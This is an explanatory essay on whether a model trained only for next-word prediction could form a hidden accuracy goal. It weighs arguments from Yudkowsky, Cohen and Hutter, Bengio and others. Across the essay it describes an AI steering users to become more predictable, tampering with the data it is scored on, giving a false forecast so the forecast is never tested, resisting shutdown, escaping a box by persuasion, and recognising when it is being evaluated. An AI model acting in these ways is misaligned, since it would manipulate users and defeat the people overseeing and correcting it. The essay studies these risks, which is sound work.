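# Does an AI trained only to predict the next word have a hidden goal that could lead it to harm people?

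## The oracle, its training and the argument for danger

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that affects the world only by answering questions. Writers on AI safety have discussed the design since the 2000s, mostly as a way to benefit from a machine much cleverer than people without letting it act on its own. Large language models made the subject less hypothetical, because developers start building them by training a program to predict the next word of existing text, and a program that only predicts text resembles an oracle. Some theorists argue that this training, though it seems fairly harmless, could leave a powerful system with an unstated goal of predicting accurately, and that the system could pursue this goal by changing the world or by stopping people from interfering with it.

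### Why people proposed oracles

*Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the design and ways of controlling it. Much of an oracle's appeal is that it would need to know little about right and wrong. An AI that acts on its own needs good values, and people don't agree on values. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper, gives the example of libertarians, communists, Kantians and neo-Nazis each building an autonomous AI that they consider safe. Their machines would be very different, but they would all want the same thing from a safe oracle, which is that it stays in its box and answers accurately.

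The box also helps by closing off the physical escape routes, and the operators can add further controls, such as resetting the machine after every run or allowing it only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined". In a message to a mailing list, Bostrom also gave a tactical reason for starting with an oracle. He said it might be easier to persuade people to ask an oracle a few wise questions first than to build a friendly world-transforming AI.

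Nobody in this group thought that a box was enough to make an oracle safe, because its answers still affect the world. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this by role-play. He played a boxed AI, and other people played gatekeepers who would earn $10 by keeping him in. In three of five attempts, he talked the gatekeeper into letting him out. Five games between people are weak evidence about machines, but they make it hard to assume that a text channel is harmless. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* concludes that oracles are "not particularly safe" but "strictly safer" than general AIs.

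Most of this early work was about how to contain a finished superintelligence, which was assumed to have goals of its own. The wiki entry also describes an information machine with no goals, an idea from a taxonomy that Luke Muehlhauser published based on a draft by Daniel Dewey. One kind is the "Predictor", which takes a body of data and returns a probability distribution over future data. A language model that has only been trained to predict the next word closely fits that description. The dispute is about whether such a model really has no goals.

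### How next-word training works

Training starts with a large collection of text and a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and then repeats a short series of steps many times.

The network receives a stretch of text, say "The ferry to the island leaves from the". It returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.25 for "harbour", 0.2 for "north" and 0.0001 for "soup", and the probabilities add up to 1. The training program looks up the token that came next in the real text and computes a penalty called the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. If the real text continued with "harbour", the penalty is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The penalty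 would be 4.61 nats for a probability of 0.01, 0.69 for 0.5 and zero for 1.

The program then works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the penalty, and nudges the parameter in the direction that lowers it. If the nudges lift "harbour" from 0.25 to 0.26, the penalty on that example falls from 1.39 to 1.35 nats. In practice each round of nudges pools many passages, and the thing that training pushes down is the average over all their tokens:

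L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the network gives the token in position t after receiving all the tokens before it. An average of 1.39 nats is about the uncertainty of a guess among four equally likely tokens.

The training objective, lowering L, describes what the training procedure does to the network. An internal goal would instead be an outcome that the network itself represents and uses to compare its options and choose among them. The argument for danger depends on inferring such a goal from the training objective.

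During training, the text already exists when the network makes its prediction. If the author wrote "north", then "north" is the right answer and also part of the network's next input, however much probability the network gave "harbour". When people use the finished network, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, which is how a predictor produces whole paragraphs. There is no real next word to compare with, so the network gets no penalty and its parameters don't change.

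### Predictors and the assistants made from them

Very few people in 2026 talk to a pure next-word predictor, which developers call a base model. The assistants and agents in general use have also gone through post-training, in which developers often use reinforcement learning. The system produces an answer or carries out a task, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents tied to a "base policy" that is "purely predictive". Training penalises these agents for drifting too far from the probabilities that the base policy would have given.

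Much of the alarming evidence about AI behaviour comes from systems given further training (post-training) after learning to predict the next word, so it doesn't settle whether the predictor itself has a hidden goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points to growing evidence of deception, self-preservation and resistance to shutdown, but studies of this kind typically test assistants and agents after post-training. If one of these systems resists being switched off, the tendency might come from the rewards of post-training, from human behaviour in the training text, or from something that next-word training creates by itself. Testing the finished system alone can't show which. Similarly, a polite assistant doesn't show that the predictor underneath was harmless, since post-training may have produced the politeness.

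Bengio and colleagues think that learning to imitate human writing plausibly leads an AI to imitate human drives. They think post-training makes this worse because, unlike next-word training, it explicitly rewards outputs for their effect on the people judging them.

### The argument in four links

The case that a pure predictor could be dangerous runs through four claims.

- (A) Training for low log loss creates an accuracy goal, meaning an internal goal of making one's predictions come out accurate.
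- (B) The goal reaches beyond the next word, perhaps to the rest of a conversation, perhaps to every prediction the system will ever make.
- (C) The system can affect what it is scored on, and doing so pays. Some situations are easier to predict than others, and the system's own outputs help decide which ones arise.
- (D) It therefore guards its predictions against people, who might switch it off, retrain it or just behave erratically, and it does this at their cost.

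Each of these can fail while the others stand.

Link A fails if the network predicts well without aiming at anything, as a tide table does. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists what a powerful language model might be internally, including a loose collection of heuristics, a model of which tokens tend to follow which, a simulator of various human characters, and an agent that pursues some stand-in for accuracy, such as grammatical sentences. Any of these could score well without having accuracy as a goal. The paper also argues that prediction is a simple objective, so developers have a better chance of getting a model to adopt it than most other goals. It presents this as grounds for hope, but for anyone who accepts the rest of the chain it is a reason for concern, because it makes Link A more likely.

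A system could have an accuracy goal and still be myopic, choosing each output only for that output's own score. In that case link B fails, because the system would never make a worse prediction now to make later words easier to predict, and it would have no reason to follow a plan that would improve its scores next week.

For link C there is a thought experiment by Yitz, a contributor to LessWrong, about a chatbot on the public internet with no training except next-word prediction. The developers keep training it after release, on fresh text that includes its own conversations. Some topics and moods make people more predictable, so a chatbot that steered its users towards them would get a better score. The size of the prize is easy to work out. Suppose that in open conversation the model gives the user's actual next word a probability of 0.25, and that in a stock exchange of pleasantries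 it manages 0.9. The penalty per word falls from 1.39 nats to 0.11. Yitz had chatbots rewrite the essay and claims no expertise, so it's best read as an illustration. It is a useful one because it states its assumption openly: the training has to continue on text that the system helped to shape. Training on a fixed store of old text doesn't meet that condition. Yitz also leaves link B open, asking whether a real model optimises its score on the next token or its total over a whole run. (A published forecast can affect its own score as well, by helping to bring about what it predicts.)

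Resisting an engineer (link D) requires much more of the system than steering a chat towards small talk (link C). The system would have to foresee the interference, expect resistance to work, and count the predictions it would otherwise miss out on as a loss. The third condition matters because a system whose only goal was to minimise its total penalty would have no reason to resist being switched off, since it collects no penalties when it makes no predictions.

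The conclusion requires all four steps to be true. Someone who gave each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument a one in sixteen chance. Those numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree about most of the steps and still disagree widely about the danger. The calculation also covers only this one route to harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes another that doesn't require an accuracy goal. In this route, a model imitates people by predicting their writing, and because people have goals, it may generate words that act out a goal nobody mentioned in the prompt.

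### Who presses the worry and who disputes it

Yudkowsky has argued a version of this since well before modern language models. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), he responded to the oracle proposal by arguing that a machine needs goals even to decide how to think. The LessWrong wiki entry extends his reasoning to the conclusion that an oracle might turn all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, killing everything alive, because more computing power would help it reach correct beliefs.

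The most direct opponents are the AI researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend systems trained to predict what a human would do next, a class that includes models trained on human text. They begin with a plain observation: no human being has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a terrible imitation of one. They then reply to six arguments for the opposite view. The one closest to the four links is what they call the Attention Director Argument, which they trace to Yudkowsky's writing of 2008 and restate in five steps:

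1. Imitating people means predicting what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, namely an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are best served by first taking complete control over humanity, if possible, and using all available resources.
5. The part of the system that directs attention will recognise this and do it.

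Cohen and Hutter object to the fourth and fifth steps. They question link B by pointing out that an accurate prediction is quite a short-term goal, and they challenge link C by denying that the attention-directing part would come to understand its choices as affecting the outside world. Their objections don't depend on denying that a goal-directed part could exist.

Cohen and Hutter also report that the people who made the six arguments differ in how firmly they hold them. Paul Christiano thinks his may be correct for the systems people will actually build, and Gwern Branwen presents his scenario as plausible enough to discuss. None of the six arguments had been peer reviewed, although Cohen and Hutter add that many people take them seriously. In their defence of imitation, Cohen and Hutter state that some other types of AI deserve worry, and both worked on the 2025 paper about how reinforcement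 learning can overwhelm a predictive base policy.

In *Jeremy Gillen’s Shortform*, Jeremy Gillen recalls telling an audience new to the field that reinforcement learning is what makes a language model potentially dangerous, and that a model without it is just a simulator and unlikely to become a misaligned agent. He now thinks he was wrong, and partly blames the "ambient memes of the time".

Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, describe the worry almost step by step. A capable system that minimises prediction error might learn to influence the world it is supposed to model, and any persistent goal, even accuracy, might lead it to seek self-preservation and resources. They believe they have an answer, but it applies to Scientist AI, their own design for a predictor. Its training never favours or penalises a model for the effects of its deployed answers, and it learns from text that separates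 facts from people's claims. They are much less reassuring about ordinary next-word training on raw human text.

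## What accuracy means for a predictor

Link A of the argument claims that training creates an internal goal of predicting accurately. "Accurately" can mean several things, though, and some of them would give a system no reason to interfere with the world at all. For a next-word predictor there are at least five candidates:

- Low loss on a stored text. The words already exist, and accuracy means giving high probability to the ones that are there.
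- A match with text that will appear after the prediction, such as tomorrow's newspaper.
- Calibration. Of all the events to which the system gives a 30% chance, about 30% happen.
- The best total score over a whole deployment, which might involve doing badly on one word to make later words easier.
- A good score in the computer's records, whether or not the predictions deserve it.

### Stored text and text nobody has written yet

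A system whose only goal was low loss on the stored training text would gain nothing by influencing people, since its outputs can't change that text. It's unclear, though, what that goal would mean once people use the finished model and there is no stored text to match. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats this as a question about the predictor's "camera", the paper's term for whatever process turns events in the world into the data the system predicts. For a language model, the camera is the whole process in which people post about events and software collects, filters and tokenises the pages.

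The goal of predicting accurately could carry over from training to new text in different ways. The system might predict what would come next if the current text were part of the training set, a hypothetical it can do little to change. Or it might predict what a fixed data-collection process records, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". Those years are over, so publishing something today can't change what was recorded. Without the end date, the target would include pages that people write next year, perhaps after reading the model's answers, so the system could make its predictions more accurate by influencing what people write. The target fits a training set from 2022 equally well with or without the end date, so good performance in training doesn't show which version a network has learned.

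The evidence about how real models treat the future is limited and messy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that one GPT-3.5 model often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had accepted them with earlier dates. This suggests that the model treated text from the future as fiction. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again when dated 2100, and it accepted a story about snow in New York in July. The paper draws only a weak conclusion, and the model is now very old. Developers could also change this behaviour, for example by training on text in date order, so that the network always has to predict something later than anything it has seen. That would make the model a better forecaster, but would also bring its target closer to something that its own answers can affect.

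### The two parts of log loss

Suppose that several outcomes x are possible, with true probabilities q(x), and that a forecaster gives them the probabilities p(x). The forecaster pays −ln p(x) if x happens, so the expected log loss is −Σ q(x) ln p(x). Writing ln p(x) as ln q(x) − ln(q(x)/p(x)) splits this sum in two:

−Σ q(x) ln p(x) = −Σ q(x) ln q(x) + Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

expected log loss = entropy of the outcome + KL divergence of the forecast from the true distribution

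The entropy is the loss that remains for someone who knows the true probabilities. It measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and no forecast can reduce it. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the extra loss from giving the wrong probabilities. It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. This follows from the fact that ln z is never more than z − 1, so the negative of the divergence, Σ q(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), is at most Σ p(x) − Σ q(x), which is zero. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) gives the same decomposition for forecasts in general, and *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) labels the two terms "irreducible" and "approximation".

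The two parts are hard to measure separately for real text because nobody knows the true probabilities. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) measured a language model's average loss on a collection of texts at 2.56 nats per token, roughly the uncertainty of a guess among 13 equally likely tokens. The true entropy can't be higher, but it could be lower, since some of the 2.56 nats may be the model's error.

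On stored text, the entropy is fixed for any given amount of context, so the network can lower its loss only by improving its forecast. The honest forecast then has the lowest expected loss. This makes log loss (with its sign reversed) a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that an honest forecaster maximises in expectation when the forecast can't affect the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, found this last condition stated explicitly in a 1956 paper by McCarthy. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the forecast can affect the outcome.

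A coin toss illustrates the problem. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so even a perfect forecaster has an average log loss of 0.693 nats per toss. Now suppose the forecaster can also make the coin land heads 99% of the time.

| Coin | Forecast for heads | Entropy | KL divergence | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Fair | 90% | 0.693 | 0.511 | 1.204 |
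| Pushed to 99% heads | 50% | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.693 |
| Pushed to 99% heads | 99% | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |

Pushing the coin so that it lands heads 99 times in 100, and then honestly forecasting 99%, cuts the loss from 0.693 to 0.056 nats. Someone who checked the forecasts against the results would find nothing wrong. For the same reason, a developer who saw a chatbot's average loss fall during deployment couldn't tell from that number alone whether the forecasts had improved or the users had become more predictable.

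A forecaster can lower its expected penalty by lying if somebody acts on its forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm in which a decision-maker chooses between two actions, the first with a 50% chance of a good result and the second with a 25% chance. If the adviser is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the adviser's expected penalty under the logarithmic score is 0.693 nats. If the adviser falsely gives the first action a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the second, where an honest forecast has an expected penalty of only 0.562 nats. Nobody tests the false forecast, because nobody takes the first action. Boeken and colleagues find the same pattern with the Brier score, which penalises squared error. The adviser's expected penalty falls from 0.25 to about 0.19.

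### A score without the entropy

If the penalty were the KL divergence alone, the honest forecasts in the coin table would both have a penalty of zero, and the forecaster would have no reason to influence the outcome. So "keep the log loss low" and "give the true probabilities" are different goals, but they lead to different behavior only when the system can affect the outcome. Training on stored text can't favor one over the other, because the entropy there is constant and any adjustment to the network that lowers the expected log loss lowers the divergence by the same amount. Training with log loss is therefore no evidence that a network has learned the more dangerous goal of keeping the log loss low, or that it has learned either goal.

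Developers would have trouble using the divergence as a score in a live setting because calculating it requires the true probabilities, which are what the forecaster is supposed to estimate. Boeken and colleagues instead estimate the divergence from repeated outcomes. They prove that an unbiased estimate is enough to make correct forecasts optimal, provided a correct forecast exists. However, their estimators require at least two outcomes under each condition, and a particular conversation usually happens only once.

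Hudson's neater method is to score each forecaster relative to a rival. Both predict the same outcome, so the same entropy appears in both losses and cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other, leaving only the difference between their divergences. If one forecaster makes the world more predictable, the other benefits just as much.

Removing the entropy helps less if the forecaster is imperfect. The zeros in the table assume that it can find the true probabilities, but a real network has limited computing power and may predict simple situations more accurately. Suppose its divergence is 0.3 nats per word in open conversation and 0.02 in an exchange of pleasantries. (These numbers are invented.) Steering people towards pleasantries would then lower its divergence by 0.28 nats per word, even under a score that ignores entropy. More computing power could also reduce the divergence, so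 a divergence score would not remove the motive in the old scenario where an oracle turns everything around it into computing hardware.

Calibration is a much weaker requirement. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average log loss of 0.611 nats a day. Another forecaster uses a barometer and says 50% on half of the days and 10% on the rest. If rain follows at those rates, this forecaster is equally well calibrated but has an average loss of 0.509 nats. The weather is the same for both, so the reduction comes entirely from the barometer's information. Catt shows that the largest reduction information can bring is exactly its mutual information with the outcome, which is 0.102 nats here.

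A system that aimed only at calibration would not need the barometer, let alone control over the weather. It could in principle repair a bad record by making it rain more often, but changing the forecast would be far easier. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model can pass their test of calibration without knowing any language, by giving every possible string the same probability. We would expect a well-trained predictor to be well calibrated, but its calibration is very little evidence of what it is aiming at, if anything.

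### The recorded score and the deserved score

All of this assumes that somebody records the results correctly. Suppose the coin is still fair, but the clerk who records the tosses always writes "heads". A forecaster who gives heads a 99.9% chance has a recorded loss of 0.001 nats per toss. Measured against the real tosses, the same forecast has an expected loss of 3.45 nats per toss. A system whose goal was a low recorded loss would benefit from the clerk's habit and might try to cause it, whereas a system whose goal was to be right about the coin would gain nothing from it.

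*Conditioning Predictive Models* illustrates a similar gap between a camera and the world with an example from Christiano and colleagues' work on eliciting a model's hidden knowledge. A camera watches a diamond in a vault, and an AI predicts what the camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI would then predict the same image as if the diamond were safe, so people who use its predictions to choose a plan could choose one in which the diamond is stolen and the screen hides the theft. The prediction would still be accurate, because the AI's target is the camera's image.

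The text a language model is trained to predict goes through many steps before it reaches the training file, so there are many places to interfere. A system could make the text more predictable by influencing what people think, flooding websites with repetitive pages, altering the software that collects the pages, or overwriting the final file. Which of these counts as tampering depends on what the system was supposed to predict. If the target is what people write, persuading people changes the real outcome, while overwriting the file only falsifies the record. If the target is what the file contains, both change the real outcome.

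Neither a divergence score nor myopia closes this route. A divergence score doesn't help if the computer calculates it from a falsified record, because a record that always contains the same word is easy to match perfectly. Myopia doesn't help much because a system whose only goal was a good score on the current word would still achieve it if it could get a loss of zero recorded for that word. Ordinary next-word training is protected because the network's probabilities have no normal way to alter the file or the program that computes the loss.

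### Accurate about text, wrong about the world

A network can predict human writing well and still give false statements a high probability, because people write false things. Suppose that 80% of the texts that open with "Bats are" continue with "blind" and 20% with "not blind". (Again the figures are made up, and treating "not blind" as one token keeps the sums simple.) A network that gives "blind" 0.8 and "not blind" 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.500 nats. Bats can in fact see, but a network that gives "not blind" 0.99 has an expected loss of 3.686 nats, so training would push its predictions towards those of the first network.

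The better-scoring network may still contain the correct fact, which it needs to predict what zoologists write. A few lines of context from a zoology textbook should change its predictions a lot. If they don't, the network is failing at text prediction too, because repeating a popular mistake is good prediction only where the author would have made it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which frequent patterns in the training text pull a model towards continuations that don't fit the prompt.

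A network can also produce false statements when its training text contains no mistakes. If it has to continue "Her birthday is" for someone the training text never mentions, the best forecast gives each date a probability of about 1/365. There is nothing wrong with that forecast, but when software draws one date from it and prints it, the sentence reads like a statement of fact and is false about 364 times out of 365.

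Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. They turn any language model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid according to the probability the model assigns them. Under their assumptions, a model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its rate of misclassification, so it will generate errors where the facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has had only next-word training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid all such errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would predict text poorly, since people seldom write that after "Her birthday is", so a more truthful model sometimes gets a worse text score.

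Training a network to predict text has a practical advantage over training it to give true answers, because checking a prediction takes no human judgement. To train for true answers, somebody has to supply the truth and decide what makes an answer good. A system that aimed only at being correct could fill its answers with details that are easy to get right but useless to the person asking. Predicting text avoids that problem because the network doesn't need a separate account of what people want from an answer, but it also means that nothing in the training favours useful answers.

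*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives an example of this drawback. The researchers gave a GPT-3.5 model (one with post-training, so not a pure predictor) the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and the model wrote an opening stating that there is no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, a research group in the field, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. The model's knowledge of the problem had not changed, but presenting the title as an ARC report made a different kind of document more likely. Bengio and colleagues want to address this in the training data by separating "someone claimed x" from x.

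## Whether training for accuracy creates a wish for accuracy

Link A holds only if the network itself comes to aim at accuracy in one of these senses. *Dreams of Friendliness* makes the oldest argument that this must happen. In it, Yudkowsky argues that an oracle "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose what to look into, which methods to try and which of countless possible replies to return. He was responding to people who propose oracles, who tend to say that such a machine wouldn't need goals because it would just answer questions.

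He also argued that people miss this because they don't notice their own goals when they answer simple questions. Someone who is asked the time and says "7:30" doesn't feel that they wanted anything. But they did want to answer, and to do so they used a watch they had bought and turned their head, a skill they learned as an infant. In an oracle, he argued, the goal of answering questions must give rise to subgoals, such as acquiring information and improving its own code.

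The oracle he had in mind rewrites itself until it is superintelligent. A next-word predictor doesn't rewrite itself, since the training program chooses its text and changes its parameters. Only the part of his argument about limited computation applies to it. No network can work out everything that might bear on the next word, so something has to determine what it works out.

Yudkowsky supports this with an argument from probability. Filling a computer's memory at random would almost never produce a machine that gives brilliant answers, so a machine that does must come from powerful optimization. That seems right, but it doesn't show where the optimization happens. In a language model, much of it happens during training, when a separate program adjusts the parameters. Yudkowsky lets readers "quibble about terminology" as long as they accept that the optimization pressure exists. But the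 terminology matters a lot for link A, because pressure that shaped a network in the past is not the same as an aim the network has now.

### The attention director and what it would believe

According to the attention director argument, which Cohen and Hutter trace to Yudkowsky's essay, the part of the network that chooses what to think about would seek control over humanity in order to predict accurately. For example, predicting the next sentence of a commentary on a chess game might require calculating some of the moves or recalling how the commentator talks. The attention director would be whatever divides the network's effort between these two tasks.

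It isn't obvious that this needs a goal at all. A sorting machine sends each letter down the right chute by its postcode, and nothing in the machine compares one delivery with another. A network could direct its computation by learned rules in much the same way. Cohen and Hutter leave this objection aside. In their article, which *AI Magazine* published in November 2025, they grant that the attention director is a goal-directed "subagent" and ask what it would believe about the effects of its own choices. Their reply goes roughly like this:

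1. Anything that pursues a goal must have beliefs about what its actions lead to.
2. If two models of those effects fit past experience and one is much simpler, the subagent is unlikely to take the complicated one seriously.
3. The subagent's actions are choices about what to compute. They have never had a visible effect outside the computation before it finished.
4. Model N, in which the choices affect only the computation and nothing after it ends, therefore fits everything the subagent has experienced.
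5. Model M, in which the choices control a computer on planet Earth and can affect things around it, is much more complicated.
6. So the subagent won't understand its actions as affecting the outside world, and it won't try to take that world over.

In the chess case, Model N might include an estimate of how much calculating the moves would raise the forecast's expected accuracy. Model M would also have to include the fact that calculating them changes the state of a processor in some building, along with any effects of that change.

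Step 3 needs some defence, because real computers do have small physical effects on their surroundings. *Dreams of Friendliness* itself points out that a spinning hard drive shifts objects outside the room by a minuscule distance. Cohen and Hutter accept that such side channels may exist, but note that there would have to be a first time a subagent exploited one. A subagent is unlikely to discover one by accident, because engineers work hard to stop ordinary computation from disturbing anything else. It is also unlikely to search for one deliberately, since a subagent that believes Model N has no reason to look.

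Cohen and Hutter argue that a network doesn't automatically get Model M by learning to predict what people write, even though this requires a detailed picture of the Earth, including the computer that runs the network. This answers the obvious objection to step 5. They give two reasons. First, a picture of the Earth includes only the choices the subagent actually makes, whereas choosing requires an estimate of what would follow from the other options. Second, the physics of a modelled world never determines where an agent's actions enter it, so the model needs an extra rule for that. In Model N the rule is short, because "attention choice" is just a variable to set, but in Model M the rule has to pick out one computer on a modelled Earth and change its state to match each option under consideration.

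They also argue that training would produce a subagent only to the extent that it helped the predictor, and that working out what happens after the prediction is finished would be wasted effort.

### A predictor that has read about AI training

People often learn what their actions do by reading, before they have seen any effect. A patient who has read how a brain scanner works can expect, on the first visit, that imagining a tune will change the picture on the screen. Language models train on text about data centres, training runs and language models, so a subagent could perhaps draw a similar conclusion about the machine it runs on.

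Reading wouldn't refute Model N, though. Both models use the same picture of the Earth, which includes facts about data centres, and in ordinary training they always give the same result for how a choice will affect the current prediction. But reading might make the missing connection simpler to describe. If the network's picture of the world already has an entry for "the computer running this predictor", Model M needs only a pointer to that entry and a rule for altering it.

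Cohen and Hutter give good reasons to think that this extra part makes the model's description longer, but they don't estimate by how much, and their conclusion depends on the amount. One standard way to apply Occam's razor is to halve a model's plausibility for every additional bit in its description. Model M would then be about a million times less plausible than Model N if the extra part added 20 bits, but only 32 times less plausible if it added 5, which would hardly justify ignoring Model M.

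Even then, the motive is weak if the subagent's goal is a single forecast, because it can gain at most the penalty it would otherwise expect. If that penalty is 1.39 nats and there is about a 3% chance that Model M is right, even the best plan for changing the world would save only about 0.04 nats in expectation, before subtracting for the computation spent on planning. A subagent that cared about every future forecast would have far more to gain. Model N would also be inadequate for it, because Model N stops when the current computation does. So the reply is much stronger if link B fails, and it mostly wouldn't apply to a predictor that knew about its own training and cared about its later scores.

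Studies of whether models understand their own situation have mostly examined a narrower understanding than Model M would need. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels: recognising that one is an AI, telling contexts such as testing and deployment apart, understanding one's own training, reasoning about what one's outputs mean for one's future, and predicting one's own behaviour. According to the paper, current frontier models robustly recognise that they are AIs and are beginning to tell contexts apart. Model M would need at least the third level, and probably some of the fourth.

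Frontier models can tell tests from real use fairly well. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which nine frontier models reached an AUROC of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. (AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5.) *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment and often understood their exact purpose. But Claude Sonnet 3.7, like frontier models generally, is an assistant with post-training, so these results provide little evidence about a pure predictor.

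A model can also have an ability without using it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether an exchange is a test doesn't show whether it recognised the test while answering the original prompt. The same problem affects a task in *AwarenessBench* (2026) that asks models whether they are in training, evaluation or deployment. A correct answer would show that the network can classify the text when asked, but not that any part of it uses this knowledge otherwise.

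*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and followed the Olmo3 family from its base model, a pure predictor, through several stages of post-training. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. In all six models, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer.

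That result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it might sound. The text that follows an exam question tends to differ from the text that follows a customer's request, so a network can lower its log loss by distinguishing the two, even if it represents nothing about itself. The probes also separated testing from deployment, which doesn't show that a model can tell it is in training. The result therefore leaves open whether a base model could connect its own computation with a machine on Earth, the connection Model M needs.

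### Being selected for accuracy and aiming at it

Cohen and Hutter grant that a part of the network aims at accuracy, which is most of link A. Training alone doesn't guarantee this. A network might have a low loss because it aims at a low loss, or because it has learned spelling, chess and the style of Victorian novels. If two such networks make the same predictions, the training program can't distinguish between them. The loss also isn't one of the network's inputs, since the training program computes it after the network has returned its probabilities.

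The AI researcher Alex Turner has made a similar argument about reinforcement learning, where the training score is called reward. He claims that reward is not the optimization target. Reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and that computation may have been about the task rather than the reward. *Two notions of a goal* discusses this claim and distinguishes two things that people call goals: target states, which a system acts to bring about, and success metrics, which measure how well it did. Low log loss is clearly a success metric for a next-word predictor, but Link A holds only if it is also a target state.

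Turner's claim is contested even for reinforcement learning. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports Gwern Branwen's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is plausible for an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. The equivalent in a next-word predictor would be a part that calculates the expected penalty of each possible forecast and returns the one with the lowest.

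Such a part would be useless on stored text. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the network's best forecast is its own best estimate of the probabilities, and a search through the alternatives would only return that estimate. An accuracy goal could help only with choosing what to compute, which is where Yudkowsky's argument began. The attention director is therefore the most promising place to look for an accuracy goal, but a set of learned habits could do the same job.

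In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the essayist Scott Alexander compares AIs with humans. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either, and a monk whose brain was shaped for reproduction can take a vow of celibacy. Alexander adds that the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input, but people doing arithmetic don't feel as if they are predicting anything.

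Alexander also gives an example from inside a language model. Researchers at Anthropic studied how their model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network represents quantities such as the position in the line as points along twisting curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Training for prediction shaped this mechanism, but nothing in his description looks like a wish to predict well. This is a single mechanism for a very narrow task, so it can't rule out an accuracy goal elsewhere in the network.

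Alexander is arguing against people who say that language models can't think because they only predict the next word. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against the same view in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website for their 2025 book about AI risk. They ask the reader to imagine a transcript in which a student interviews a physics professor. To predict the professor's new answer reliably, a network needs to reason about physics roughly as well as the professor does. Predicting words can therefore require a lot of understanding, and the simplicity of the training task doesn't limit what the network learns.

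This is a good reply to anyone who infers that a predictor must be stupid or can't contain goals, but it doesn't show that a predictor has the goal of being accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training for pure prediction would eventually produce internal parts that steer, because the network would need to direct its attention to the relevant parts of a problem, which is the 2008 argument again. They also note that the best way to predict something is often to steer the world, as when a scientist designs and runs an experiment. But a scientist can act and see the result before making a prediction. A network that receives stored text can't run the experiment, so the example doesn't show that a network that steers its attention would also steer the world.

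Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very good predictor to end up with various strange pursuits besides prediction, so their argument doesn't depend on it having a goal of accuracy. They call the whole question moot because developers now also train models to complete tasks.

### Acting as if there were a goal

Some of the disagreement about link A comes from the word "goal". On one account, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal if it is useful to understand its behaviour as an attempt to achieve something. In this sense, any good next-word predictor has the goal of predicting the next word, much as a tide table has the goal of predicting tides. Link A is then true but gives no reason to worry, because describing a system's usual behaviour this way doesn't tell us what it would do if it could influence its score.

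The rest of the chain depends on the system having an internal goal. A system with such a goal might do something new because it would bring about the outcome it aims for. For example, it might give an odd answer to make a user more predictable. Researchers can't tell whether a network has such a goal from its normal performance alone.

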